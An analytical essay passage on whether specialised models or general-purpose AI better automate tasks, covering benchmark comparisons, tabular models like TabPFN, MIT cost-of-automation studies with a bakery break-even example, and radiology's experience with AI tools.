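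RETFound came first on only one of the four tasks, grading diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale, where it scored 71.15%. Isztl and colleagues attribute this to the fine distinctions between grades and the very uneven number of images in each.

Using a pretrained model mattered far more than which one was used. Pretraining raised average accuracy by 5 to 18 points, depending on the task. On macular oedema, one small model reached 79% starting from random weights and 99% starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

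The brain and eye results are compatible. A photograph of a retina is a flat colour image, and the features a model learns from ordinary photographs seem to carry over to it. A brain study is a stack of grey slices in several contrasts, and few pictures on the web resemble one. The eye models also only had to sort images into a few categories, and they had thousands of labelled examples to learn from. But the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because specialised pretraining did help on the retinopathy task, which had the most images, at 143,669.

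### Picking from a list of answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs*, tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. Jev picks an answer from a list of options and gives a probability for each, but it can't write text. Only the form of its output is specialised, and other researchers have tried it on medical, legal and scientific decisions. This makes it one of the few models that are both discriminative and fairly general.

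Li and colleagues compared Jev with 19 language models on 13 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table covers six of the benchmarks and gives the median score of the study's six leading language models, which include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Benchmark | Content | Jev | Leading models, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Academic knowledge, corrected answer key | 95.0% | 93.2% |
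| ARC-Challenge | School science | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Similar subjects, more reasoning | 82.3% | 88.1% |
| AQuA-RAT | Mathematical word problems | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| MathQA | Mathematical word problems | 75.0% | 92.7% |

Jev had the highest score of all 20 models on MMLU-Redux and ARC-Challenge, although it led Gemini by only 0.1 points on ARC-Challenge. It came last on MathQA, slightly behind Mistral 7B, a small, older model that trailed Jev by at least 13 points on every other benchmark.

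The likely reason is that Jev can't write out intermediate steps. Suppose pens cost $2 for three and a shopper buys 15 with a 10% discount. A language model can write that 15 pens are five lots, that five lots cost $10 and that the discount leaves $9, and each line becomes part of the input for the next. Jev has to go straight from the question to an option. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that writing out the reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU but by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro. Jev's shortfall is also larger on MMLU-Pro, at 5.8 points compared with 1.2 on MMLU. So a task with a fixed list of answers isn't necessarily suitable for a classifier. An insurer could use one to decide whether a letter is a complaint, but using one to choose which of five sums a policy pays out would be riskier.

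The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because Li and colleagues ran each test once and took many of the older models' scores from publications that used different prompts. Jev scored 89.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when Li and colleagues tested it but 95.5% when another team did, probably because the teams presented the options differently. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a gap of 17.7 points on MathQA.

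McDermott and colleagues place Jev close to their "discriminative" recipe for a general model, in which the model trains on many pairs of inputs and questions and answers each question directly. In their "generative" recipe, a model might simulate a patient's future many times and count how often the patient returns to hospital within 30 days. The simulator can answer questions that nobody thought of during training, but some of its training goes into details that don't help answer any question. Vapnik made much the same objection to generative classifiers.

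### Specialist text with few examples

Training a model on a domain's own text can fail to help even when the task lies inside that domain. *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (Perera, Abaeiani and colleagues, 2026) compares two BERT-type models on finding passages about social tipping points, the thresholds at which a small change sets off a rapid, self-sustaining shift in society. RoBERTa had learned from general text, while ClimateBERT had also learned from more than two million paragraphs about climate. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 90 hand-labelled examples, 90 passages of ordinary climate writing as a contrast, and some synthetic examples.

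Accuracy is a poor measure here because 117 of the 161 test passages were not about tipping points, so a program that labelled every passage irrelevant would score 73%. An untuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 74.5% but found only 16% of the relevant passages. Perera and colleagues therefore relied on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. RoBERTa scored 0.337 and ClimateBERT 0.269. On the 72 clearest passages, they scored 0.742 and 0.586.

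Before the researchers added synthetic examples, ClimateBERT labelled almost everything a tipping point. They suspect that it associated climate vocabulary with a positive answer and that 90 examples were too few to correct this. This is a guess, and it fits poorly with the fact that the contrasting passages were also about climate. The result still shows that a firm should test a domain model before paying for one.

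GPT-4 was the most accurate system in the study. On 51 passages that experts had judged, it agreed with them 90% of the time without any fine-tuning, while RoBERTa agreed 80% of the time. The gap amounts to about five passages, so it could easily be larger or smaller in a bigger test. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger. Despite GPT-4's higher accuracy, Perera and colleagues recommend RoBERTa for large collections because it is far cheaper to run, with a model like GPT-4 as a second check.

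Fine-tuning a general model doesn't always produce a good specialised model. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained three open-weight language models to recognise spam and phishing emails, using the same settings and the same mix of three email collections. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Fine-tuning raised Gemma 2 9B from 0.50 to 0.91 and a Mistral model from 0.70 to 0.84, but Llama 3.1 8B only from 0.59 to 0.66. When the researchers trained and tested the models on corporate emails alone, Llama reached 0.78 and Gemma scored lowest at 0.60, so a company choosing a base model by that test would have rejected the one that scored highest on the mix.

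### Tables of numbers

Much of the data that banks, insurers and hospitals use to make predictions is in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each fact. For many years, gradient-boosted trees were the usual choice for such data. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a payment exceeds $500. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Users of popular boosting programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost train a new set of trees for every table.

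TabPFN, by contrast, is a transformer that its developer, Prior Labs, trains once, on artificial tables generated by a program. A user then gives the model a whole labelled table and some new rows, and it predicts the missing labels without further training. In the latest version, the final step for classification is a weighted vote among the labelled rows. The model learns from the artificial tables which similarities between rows matter when setting the weights. For example, if it gives three earlier loan applications weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when assessing a new one, and only the first borrower defaulted, the predicted probability of default is 0.6.

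Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the model beat tuned combinations of boosted trees in about 80% of comparisons on TabArena, a collection of 51 datasets. The first TabPFN could handle about 1,000 rows. TabPFN-3 can handle a million if the table has at most 200 columns, and on 13 large datasets it did better overall than boosted trees the company had tuned for eight hours.

A developer's tests of its own product need to be checked against outside evidence, and most of that evidence agrees with them. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 outperformed CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about whether borrowers default, and on 6 of 7 about how much lenders lose when they do. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost (the 95% confidence interval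 for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047).

Hospital data is the main exception. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports XGBoost ahead on two databases of intensive-care patients, by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and by 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. TabPFN-3 led on the diabetes and heart-disease data in the same study, but by margins smaller than the variation between runs. A hospital with plenty of records should therefore try both. A bank with 50 million labelled payments has far more data than Prior Labs used to test its model.

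TabPFN's success supports training one broad model over training a separate model for each task. It fits the stroke example, since the artificial tables supply what a small dataset lacks. But it doesn't show that general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT or Claude does better. TabPFN-3's classifier is discriminative, has 53 million parameters and can't read a document such as a letter. Its developer also didn't need anybody's private data to train it.

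Language models are much weaker at this kind of prediction. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) found them well below simple traditional methods on 11 tasks. In a further test on 31 datasets, the language model was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the number of dimensions grew. Their limited success comes largely from the words around the numbers. In *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers hid the column names and the task description. A model trained on text about diabetes can link high blood glucose to the disease, but it can't apply this to a column called "feature 2". Similarly, *PHBench* (2026) found that boosted trees were substantially better than language models at predicting, from anonymised figures about product launches, which start-ups would go on to raise money from investors.

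Fine-tuning helps with tables too. *BoostLLM* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on tables, training it in stages as boosting does. The tuned model was more accurate than a method based on the much larger, untuned GPT-4o, by 6.1 points with 64 labelled examples and by 3.0 points with all the examples.

Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers on nine kinds of data, concludes that language models can compete on tables when labels are extremely scarce. With no labels at all, nobody can train a tree, but a language model can still make an informed guess. Rezaee warns that some of the good results with few labels may reflect memorisation, because the models may have seen the public test tables during training. Studies also often leave out the strongest language models, which biases the comparison against language models. *Is It Still Worth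 Training a Classical Model* (2026), for instance, deliberately tests small, cheap ones.

### What would settle the matter

A firm choosing now can start with how many labelled examples it has. With none, it has little choice but to use a general model. With a few hundred, it can adapt a pretrained model, and it should compare several. A large private dataset favours a model trained on that data, especially if the data is unlike anything on the web. The task's requirements can override the number of labels. Tasks that involve several steps of calculation need a model that can write out the steps. A card payment needs a decision in a fraction of a second, which rules out a model that generates paragraphs of text before answering.

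These rules apply to today's models and don't settle whether specialisation itself has any lasting advantage. Most of the studies change several things at once. Neuro-VL differs from GPT-5.4 in its data, image encoder, size and training against false assumptions, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Rezaee describes a case in which this kind of uncertainty misled researchers. When another team removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems, the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better.

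Rezaee also points out that "replacement" can mean several things. A general model may match a classifier's accuracy without matching its robustness, or it may only operate the classifier. For example, a chatbot that writes a program to train XGBoost has replaced the engineer, but XGBoost still makes the predictions.

The review ends by calling for a controlled experiment. For brain scans, a convincing one would fine-tune a leading general model on the same 911,506 Michigan studies, with the same corrections of false assumptions, and compare it with Neuro-VL on new scans from hospitals that supplied data to neither model. It would repeat the comparison using 1%, 10% and all of the studies. If the general model did better at every size, Michigan's advantage would come from its records, and it could do better by adapting an existing model than by designing its own. If Neuro-VL stayed ahead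 with all the data, its specialised design would explain the lead. The most damaging result for specialised models would be a new general model matching Neuro-VL without any of the Michigan scans, because even a million private records would then provide little advantage.

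## What it costs to automate one more task

A firm may leave a task to people even when an accurate model is available, because building and installing the system would cost more than it saves in pay. Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) quantify this tradeoff for computer vision, software that interprets images. Both assume that a foundation model already exists and estimate the cost of adapting it to one task, which Barnett's thought experiment took as given.

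### From exposed tasks to worthwhile ones

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which visual tasks US businesses would save money by automating. They began with exposure, meaning whether AI could technically do a task, regardless of cost or adoption. They searched O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of almost 20,000 tasks in about 1,000 occupations, for work that image recognition could do, and identified 414 tasks, such as checking that trays contain the right items. They left out driving, which needs much more than vision, and tasks in which looking takes no extra effort because it is part of other work, as when a guard searches a cell.

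Next they estimated the accuracy each task requires by asking people familiar with the work for the highest error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. They collected about nine answers per task, and the average required accuracy was 92%.

They then calculated what a system of that accuracy would cost over five years:

cost = E + D + T + Σ [ (M + K·D′) / 1.05ᵗ + (R + K·T′) / (1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ ], for t = 0 to 4

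E is the engineering work to build the system, D is the first set of labelled images, and T is the computing for training. Each year the firm also pays to maintain the system (M) and run it (R). It retrains the system K times a year with new data (D′) and computing (T′), because the world changes and the original examples no longer match it as well. In the main estimate, K is 1. The 1.05 discounts future spending by 5% a year, and the 1.22 reflects the falling price of computing.

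The cost of data depends heavily on the accuracy required. For a task with ten equally common categories, the study's formula gives about 12,000 images for 92% accuracy and about 4 million for 96%. At 16 cents per labelled image, the cost rises from about $2,000 to more than $600,000. Under the formula, halving the error always multiplies the number of images by 2^(1/0.12), or about 320. The figures for 96% are extrapolations because the experiments behind the formula never exceeded 95% accuracy, though about 40% of the tasks need more than that.

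Computing costs little by comparison. In the study's formula, training on 4 million images costs about $5, and running the system costs 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaces. The 40-cent figure is a deliberate overestimate, since one graphics chip can classify almost 14,000 images a second.

Engineering costs $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year afterwards, whatever the task. These figures come from a single IBM project, which forecast demand and did not involve images. Six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each, for six months, account for $1.44 million of the initial cost. The study therefore also includes a "bare-bones" version with free data, free computing and two part-time engineers, which costs $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year afterwards.

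The last step is to compare the system's cost with the pay of the people who do the task. A firm automates if the system is cheaper.

### How many bakers it takes

Much of the cost of automating a task is fixed, so whether automation is cheaper than human labour depends on how much work the system does. Svanberg and colleagues define the minimum viable scale as the volume of work at which the system's average cost falls to that of human labour.

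Their example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients for spoilage. A camera and a classifier could do this instead, but the bakers' checking costs only 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year, far less than the system would cost.

The system would need roughly 219 bakers to be worthwhile, ignoring data and computing costs. This is our estimate from Svanberg and colleagues' engineering figures, as they don't give a number themselves. At a 5% discount rate, $1 a year for five years, starting now, is worth 1 + 1/1.05 + … + 1/1.05⁴ = $4.55 today. Maintenance therefore adds about $1.10 million to the initial $1.765 million, for a total of $2.87 million. Each baker's checking is worth $2,880 a year, or about $13,100 over the five years in today's money, so it takes about 219 bakers to cover the total.

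| | Full engineering cost | Bare-bones cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year engineering cost | $2.87 million | $0.72 million |
| Break-even, if $48,000 includes benefits | 219 bakers | 55 bakers |
| Break-even, if benefits are extra | 151 bakers | 38 bakers |

The two break-even rows differ in whether the $48,000 already includes benefits such as health insurance. The study describes it as salary, and elsewhere multiplies wages by 1.449 to add benefits. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, calls it compensation, which suggests that benefits are already included and that 219 is the better estimate. By either estimate, a neighbourhood bakery is far below the minimum viable scale, while an industrial one might reach it.

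### What firms would automate

Svanberg and colleagues applied this test to every task and every size of firm and found that most exposed work was not worth automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US non-farm businesses.

| Who shares one system | Share of vision-task pay worth automating | Share of all pay |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, full costs | 23% | 0.4% |
| One firm, bare-bones costs | 49% | 0.8% |
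| The whole economy | 88% | 1.4% |

The 23% is a share of the pay for vision tasks, not of jobs. Only 36% of jobs include any exposed vision task, and only 8% include one that the worker's firm would gain by automating. In *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*, an article from MIT's business school, Stackpole treats the remaining 77% as a share of jobs, saying that the barriers could leave about three-quarters of jobs unchanged.

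Larger firms can profitably automate a greater share of their vision work. A company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of it, while one the size of Walmart could automate about 85%. Brookings cites a similar concentration in ordinary software, where 250 firms accounted for 85% of private spending on programs developed in-house between 2009 and 2018.

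The 23% estimate is fairly stable when the assumptions change one at a time. The most favourable change in a single cost assumption raises it only to 33%, and it would be 30% if the system were worth twice as much as the worker it replaces. The tasks differ so widely in value that automating each additional share of the work requires a much larger fall in cost than the last. Some tasks would not be worth automating even if the system cost $1,000.

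Svanberg and colleagues doubt that the economy will get close to 88% soon. A vendor could build one system and sell it to many firms, but software that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images. Firms may refuse to share the pictures needed for training. The vendor also has to win each customer, and the researchers cite a success rate as low as 20% for business software sales. In their simulation, automation takes decades if the typical scale of a system grows by 5% a year, but much of it happens within ten years if the scale grows by 20% a year.

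They also compared the pace of automation with ordinary job losses. Even if system costs halved every year and firms automated each task as soon as it became worthwhile, the yearly loss would peak at 6% to 8% of vision-task pay. US private firms eliminated about 11% of their jobs each year between 2017 and 2019, and created slightly more. The comparison supports the researchers' view that automation will be gradual, but only for vision. We can infer little from it about a general-purpose model that improves at many kinds of work in the same year.

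The 88% doesn't favour either specialised or general-purpose models. A company that sells one X-ray classifier to many hospitals spreads its costs over all of them, as OpenAI does when it sells one model to hospitals, banks and bakeries. OpenAI can spread the training cost over more tasks, but each customer still has to connect the model to its own cameras and records.

### Paying for most of the accuracy

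In the 2024 study, a firm either uses a system as accurate as its workers or uses none. The study's second author, Wensu Li, led a successor, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), in which a firm can also buy a less accurate system and leave the rest of the work to people.

To do this they needed a way to convert accuracy into working time, and they used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It can be thought of as the number of yes-or-no questions needed, on average, to find the right answer. Sorting a part into one of eight equally likely bins takes three questions. The model assumes that human working time is proportional to the number of questions left, so

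share of labour saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI what remains after the system has given its answer, and H_required what remains when an ordinary worker has finished, since workers make mistakes too. Suppose workers leave 0.2 questions' worth of uncertainty, and the system narrows eight bins to two equally likely ones, leaving one question. The system then saves (3 − 1)/(3 − 0.2), or 71%, of the labour.

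Li and colleagues support this assumption with psychology experiments in which people reacted more slowly when they had more options. These results may not carry over to jobs. A worker who only has to choose between the last two bins must still pick up the part and look at it, so the task may take almost as long as choosing among eight. The model would then overestimate the savings from partial automation.

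The cost estimates come from an experiment in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image model in 80 settings, varying the number of categories, the number of images and the size of the model, and measured its error during training. They fitted a scaling law to the results and used it to compare a small set-up with a medium one that had four times the images and a hundred times the training computation. The share of labour saved rose from 80% to 91% on a task with two categories, and from 35% to 75% on one with 500.

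The cost of accuracy is therefore convex, meaning each further improvement costs more than the last. The table uses invented numbers to show why this can make partial automation the cheapest choice. Each amount is the five-year cost of the system plus the remaining labour.

| System | Labour saved | Small firm | Large firm | Service shared by many firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | **$3m** | $10m | $100m |
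| Basic, costs $4m | 60% | $5.2m | $8m | $44m |
| Good, costs $5m | 80% | $5.6m | **$7m** | $25m |
| As accurate as a worker, costs $12m | 100% | $12m | $12m | **$12m** |

The small firm should buy nothing. The large firm should stop at 80%, because the last fifth of the labour costs $2 million and would cost $7 million to replace. The shared service should pay for full accuracy, since the last fifth of the labour costs its customers $20 million.

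Li and colleagues' estimates for the US economy follow the same pattern. If each firm built its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for visual work, with 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation, and more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. If all firms in an industry shared a system for each task, that share of pay would be 96.7%. If the whole economy did, it would be 99.6%, nearly all of it through full automation.

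The paper concludes that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Its estimates support this when firms build their own systems. When firms share systems, the same model strongly favours full automation of the visual work, so the conclusion holds only if sharing remains difficult.

Task complexity still matters when a whole industry shares a system. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks with few categories, such as spotting tampered baggage, and the model would automate nearly all of it. Zoologists spend 13% of their time identifying and counting species, which involves more than 250 categories, and the model would automate less than half of that.

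The 2024 and 2026 studies start from the same list of tasks but count different things, so their estimates of the share of vision work worth automating, 23% and 11%, do not show a decline. Suppose a delivery firm spends $1 million a year on inspecting trucks, half of it on looking and half on listening to engines and feeling tyres. Under the 2024 method, a worthwhile system saves the whole $1 million. The 2026 method counts only the looking, so a system that does 80% of it saves $400,000.

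Other changes in the newer study make automation look less attractive. Li and colleagues require the accuracy of a typical worker instead of the worst acceptable one, and they retrain each system six times a year instead of once. They also raise the engineering costs to $2.14 million at the start and $295,000 a year, to reflect higher pay for engineers. The option of partial automation has the opposite effect. Readers therefore can't tell from the two percentages whether vision systems became more or less worthwhile between the studies.

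One of the newer study's cost figures also needs checking. Its appendix lists a graphics chip's speed as 4 trillion operations an hour, whereas the 2024 study used 4 trillion a second. At the training price in the same appendix, computing for the medium set-up would cost about $19 million. With the faster speed, the paper's formula gives roughly $120,000. The hourly figure may be only a misprint, but if the estimates rely on that price, they make high accuracy look far too expensive and understate how much firms would automate by themselves.

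### Can a general model skip the customisation?

Svanberg and colleagues thought foundation models were unlikely to displace specialised ones entirely, because foundation models would lack the private data that many tasks require and because rapidly rising training costs might slow progress in building them. They accepted that a foundation model good enough to use without fine-tuning would change their results. They also expected language models to transfer between tasks more easily than vision models do.

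The second reason now looks weak. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied what it cost to run language models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. Running the leading models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and wrote out more reasoning. But the price of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Costs at the frontier rose steeply, as Svanberg and colleagues expected, but this did not stop progress. A firm that needs only a fixed level of accuracy does not have to keep up with the leading models, so it benefits from the falling price.

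In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, another study from the MIT group, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well 41 language models do written tasks without fine-tuning. The tasks came from more than 6,000 O*NET descriptions, and experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, the models would succeed on 88% to 97% of such text tasks by 2030.

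A 70% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. During the study period, models reached 80% only on tasks that take people less than about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues also put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of at most 700 words. In a real office, somebody has to find that information and connect the model to the firm's systems. The study leaves out these "last-mile" costs, which remain even though today's models are considerably stronger.

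The argument about private data still has some force, but less than it had in 2024. Svanberg and colleagues gave the example of a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. They argued that no foundation model's developer would have enough pictures of that firm's products. But the developer no longer needs them, because the manufacturer can put its catalogue in the prompt. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model accepts images and up to 922,000 tokens of input, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

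Suppose a picture takes 1,000 tokens. A catalogue of 200 parts, with one picture each, then costs $1.60 to send, or 8 cents if it is already in OpenAI's cache. That price might be acceptable for identifying a spare part if the model were accurate enough, which the manufacturer would have to test. A catalogue of 50,000 parts wouldn't fit in the model's context window. The manufacturer also couldn't fine-tune GPT-6.2 Astra on its pictures, because OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for that model. It would need a search system to select likely parts first, or a different model that it could train.

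A general model changes the cost of automating the bakery's ingredient checks. Suppose each check takes a baker ten seconds. Five bakers who each spend 6% of a 2,000-hour year on checking then make 216,000 checks, at a labour cost of $14,400. If the model uses 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per check, each check costs 1.6 cents and the yearly bill is about $3,500. The bakery would save almost $11,000 a year. Those savings are worth about $50,000 over five years, which is the most the bakery could spend on cameras, installation and maintenance without losing money.

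The bakery no longer has to pay for its own model, but it still has to pay for everything else. Even the minimal engineering budget of $720,000 is more than 14 times what the bakery could afford. A software company could make the checking product, which could run on either a general model or a small classifier, affordable by selling it to a thousand bakeries.

A general model can also be too expensive even when installation is free. A baker on $24 an hour costs two-thirds of a cent per second, so at 1.6 cents per check, the model is cheaper only if the check takes the baker more than 2.4 seconds. A worker who judges two biscuits a second on a conveyor belt costs far less per biscuit than the model. A small classifier, whose running cost is close to zero, could still replace that worker if the factory made enough biscuits to cover the engineering cost.

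Falling prices favour the general model. In September OpenAI charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and about two months later the price was a fifth lower. OpenAI also sells a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the choice for everyday work. If the price of the same accuracy fell fivefold in a year, the 2.4 seconds would fall to about half a second. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell much more slowly at low levels of performance, by a factor of only 1.7 a year in the lowest group on the science test. Prices for simple visual checks may fall at closer to that slower rate.

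Svanberg and colleagues' conclusion therefore looks right, but mainly for a reason they did not give. A general model costs too much for quick decisions made in very large numbers, such as those on card payments. For slower judgements in small firms, it has removed much of the cost that made automation unattractive. It may also make specialised systems cheaper, since coding agents can now do part of the engineers' work.

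### Exposure scores and unemployment

Before these cost studies, most forecasts of automation relied on exposure alone. Frey and Osborne combined the skills an occupation requires with people's judgements about which occupations computers could take over. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock rated how suitable each task was for machine learning. Felten and colleagues linked advances in AI to the abilities that occupations use. Webb compared the wording of patents with task descriptions.

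Some of these ratings are odd. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, Svanberg and colleagues found analysing market trends and disposing of biomedical waste among the tasks rated as highly suited to machine learning on images.

Predicting who loses work is a tougher test of the scores. Frank, Ahn and Moro compared several scores with unemployment risk, meaning the chance of receiving unemployment benefits, in broad groups of US occupations. Svanberg and colleagues repeated the test for 2010 to 2020 and added their own measures. R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in unemployment risk that a score accounts for.

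| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 0.001 |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 0.007 |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.012 |
| Webb (AI, robots and software together) | 0.089 |
| Arntz and colleagues (automation risk from the tasks in each job) | 0.107 |
| Svanberg and colleagues (vision exposure and cost together) | 0.109 |

None of the measures accounts for more than about 11% of the variation. Occupations with higher exposure scores on Felten and colleagues' measure even had a lower risk of unemployment, the opposite of what would be expected if the score predicted job losses.

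The test is somewhat unfair to all of the scores, because each score is fixed for an occupation, while unemployment also varies by month and state. If a recession doubles unemployment among cooks, no fixed score can explain the change, so a score could rank occupations perfectly and still have a low R².

Svanberg and colleagues' result is weak evidence for their view that including costs improves predictions. Their two measures together predict only slightly better than Arntz and colleagues' single measure, which ignores the cost of building a system. Vision tasks also make up only 1.6% of pay, and by the study's own estimate most were not worth automating even after 2020, so vision systems can hardly have caused much of the unemployment in the data. Occupations with many visual tasks, such as those in retail and transport, probably have a higher risk of unemployment for other reasons.

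More fundamentally, exposure is only the first of several stages. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) lists the later stages as adoption, reassignment of tasks and changes in employment, and cites evidence that firms investing in AI can grow and hire more people.

Newer measures are meant to include some of the economics. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if typical employers in a given country would cut the human labour spent on it, given the quality and cost of current technology. The same task could therefore be exposed in Switzerland but not in India, where wages are lower. Asking whether employers would cut labour is better than asking whether AI could help with a task, but the answers are still ratings, which can't replace records of what employers paid and did.

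### The missing cost data

The weakest number in both MIT studies is the engineering cost, which they take from one IBM project and apply to more than 400 tasks. Better data would come from hundreds of projects, including abandoned ones. For each project, records should separate the cost of the model from the cost of labelling data, connecting software, installing equipment, checking errors and retraining. They should also show how many people did the task before and after the project.

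The most useful comparison would have firms of different sizes automate the same task to the same error rate, once with a specialised model and once with an unmodified general one. If a general model reduced the full cost of adding a task to around $50,000, even the five-baker bakery could recover that cost, and automation could spread quickly through small firms. If the cost stayed near $700,000 because most of it was for installation and checking, better models would make little difference to the bakery, which would have to wait for someone to sell it a finished product.

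## Radiology as a test of whether accurate classifiers replace workers

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Few skilled jobs look better suited to classifiers. The input is digital, many of the questions have a definite answer, and hospitals hold millions of old scans with reports attached. Companies have sold software for the job for nearly 30 years, so we can look at what hospitals did with it instead of estimating what they ought to do, as the MIT studies had to.

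### Computer-aided mammography

The first such software to come into wide use marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). In early trials, radiologists were more accurate with the marks than without them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the software in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid $7 extra for each screening mammogram read with it. By 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of American mammograms, according to the Works in Progress article *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

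The software performed poorly in ordinary clinics. Researchers examined about 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in three states. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20% more biopsies than before but found no more cancer. Seven clinics is a small sample, but several other large studies had similar results. Another group compared the software with double reading, in which a second radiologist examines every mammogram. With the software, doctors called back 10% more women without finding more cancer, whereas a second radiologist found more cancer and slightly reduced callbacks. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

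Part of the explanation seems to be that doctors relied too much on the marks. In a 2004 experiment, 20 breast-screening specialists who read films with the marks found barely half of the cancers, while a different group who read the same films without them found 68%. The gap was largest for cancers that the software had missed, which suggests that readers assumed unmarked films showed no cancer. Differences in skill between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

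Software from the 1990s is a poor guide to the accuracy of today's classifiers. But a hospital still can't predict how accurate its doctors will be when they use a classifier from the accuracy of the classifier itself. The old software also couldn't save labour, because a radiologist had to read every film and then check the software's marks.

### Hinton's advice and the job market

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do the job better within five to ten years. The next year, researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists on a benchmark, and it can process an image in less than a second on an ordinary graphics card.

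By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI, and 1,094 of them were for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The agency authorised fewer than two a year on average until 2014, and 331 in 2025. These figures count devices that companies offer for sale, whether or not hospitals use them. All but 54 of the devices went through a streamlined route called 510(k), in which a maker compares its product with one already on the market.

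American hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In 2025 training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same decade, so the real increase was about 9%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won’t* (2026), a reposted CNN article.

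Hinton's advice was therefore bad for anyone who took it. A doctor who ignored him and began the usual five years of training in 2016 would have finished in 2021 and then earned record pay. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly.

AI could have done some of the work without affecting the job figures. If a hospital can't fill its vacancies, software that did 5% of the reading would shorten the queue of unread scans without eliminating any jobs. But many radiologists hardly use AI. A 2024 estimate was that 48% used it at all, and Issue Number One, a City University of New York journalism site, puts routine use in 2025 at around 30%. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

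### One finding per model

Most radiology models detect a single finding in a single type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT. A radiologist who wanted software to cover a day's work would need dozens of them. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the total but cover only a minority of the scans Americans have. Developers neglect other areas partly because training a model takes many labelled examples of each finding. Ultrasound is also harder because operators hold the probe at many angles.

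Partial coverage saves little time. If a hospital has models for 20 abdominal conditions, somebody still has to look at the whole scan for everything else. False alarms also add up. Even if each of the 20 models has a specificity of 95%, a patient with none of the 20 conditions gets one false alarm on average, and a radiologist has to check it.

Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist in Michigan who calls himself an optimist about AI, told Issue Number One that the tools add work because he has to verify what they flag.

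### Accuracy at the next hospital

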